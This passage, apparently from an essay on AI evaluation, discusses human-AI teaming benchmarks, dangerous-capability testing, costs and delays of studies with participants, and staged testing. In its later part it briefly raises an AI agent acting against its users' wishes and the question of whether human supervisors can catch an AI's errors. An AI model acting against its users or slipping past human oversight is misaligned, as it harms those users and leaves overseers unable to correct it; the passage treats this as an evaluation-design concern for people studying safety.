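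Some dangerous abilities may have no human counterpart. No human job involves reading every public document about a power grid in an afternoon, or running 10,000 coordinated copies of one worker. A framework based only on whom a model could replace or assist will omit such abilities unless someone has thought to add them. Conversely, a high score on a list of tasks may exaggerate how well a system would carry out a long plan in the world. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that a system can be superhuman at well-defined tasks and remain brittle in open-ended situations.

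### Testing people and AI together

Benchmarks usually measure whether a machine can do a task in place of a person. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes also measuring how much better a person can do the task with the machine. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual approach steers developers towards replacing workers and away from useful abilities such as asking for clarification or admitting uncertainty. They cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may find its mistakes harder to predict.

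They point out that tests of dangerous abilities already, in essence, test a person and an AI working together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. The novice trial suggests that testing the AI alone can also overestimate the risk, since a model's high score in virology did not carry over to the people using it.

Their suggested first experiment uses real problems from open-source software projects. Developers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and hands over its results. The AI would also work alone. Testers would record how many problems each group solved, how long it took and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without help before and after the session to see whether the developers had learned anything.

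The main drawback is the amount of people's time required. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, testers need nearly 400 attempts in each group. With three groups that include people and two hours per attempt, that comes to about 2,300 hours of skilled work for one model, whereas an automated benchmark can give results overnight. The results also depend on how good the participants are at using AI, which varies a lot and changes with practice.

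Kulveit and colleagues would limit the expense by testing in three stages. All models would first take cheap automatic tests without users. Promising models would then work with simulated users, and only systems close to release, or in need of a new baseline, would be tested with real participants. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users probably don't get tired, show human biases or vary as much as real people, so they would use simulated users only for screening. That seems right, especially for safety tests, where unusual users often matter most.

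Delay may be a harder problem than money. The novice trial ran in summer 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, after developers had released better models. Companies could shorten this delay by keeping a panel of trained participants ready, but people still need weeks to learn a laboratory skill.

Testing people and AI together is also the wrong method for some risks. A cooperative session won't show what an AI agent could do alone if it acted against its users' wishes, so testers have to examine the agent by itself. Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests of AI alone remain necessary, citing self-driving cars as an example. They also want tests of how well people detect errors when they supervise an AI that makes the decisions.

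Including the AI alone as one of the groups also shows how much people add to its performance. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person and a chess program together could beat either one alone, and the size of that advantage showed how much the person still contributed. If developers working with an AI do no better than the AI alone, they are adding nothing to the result, and a safety plan that relies on them to catch the AI's mistakes needs separate evidence that they can.
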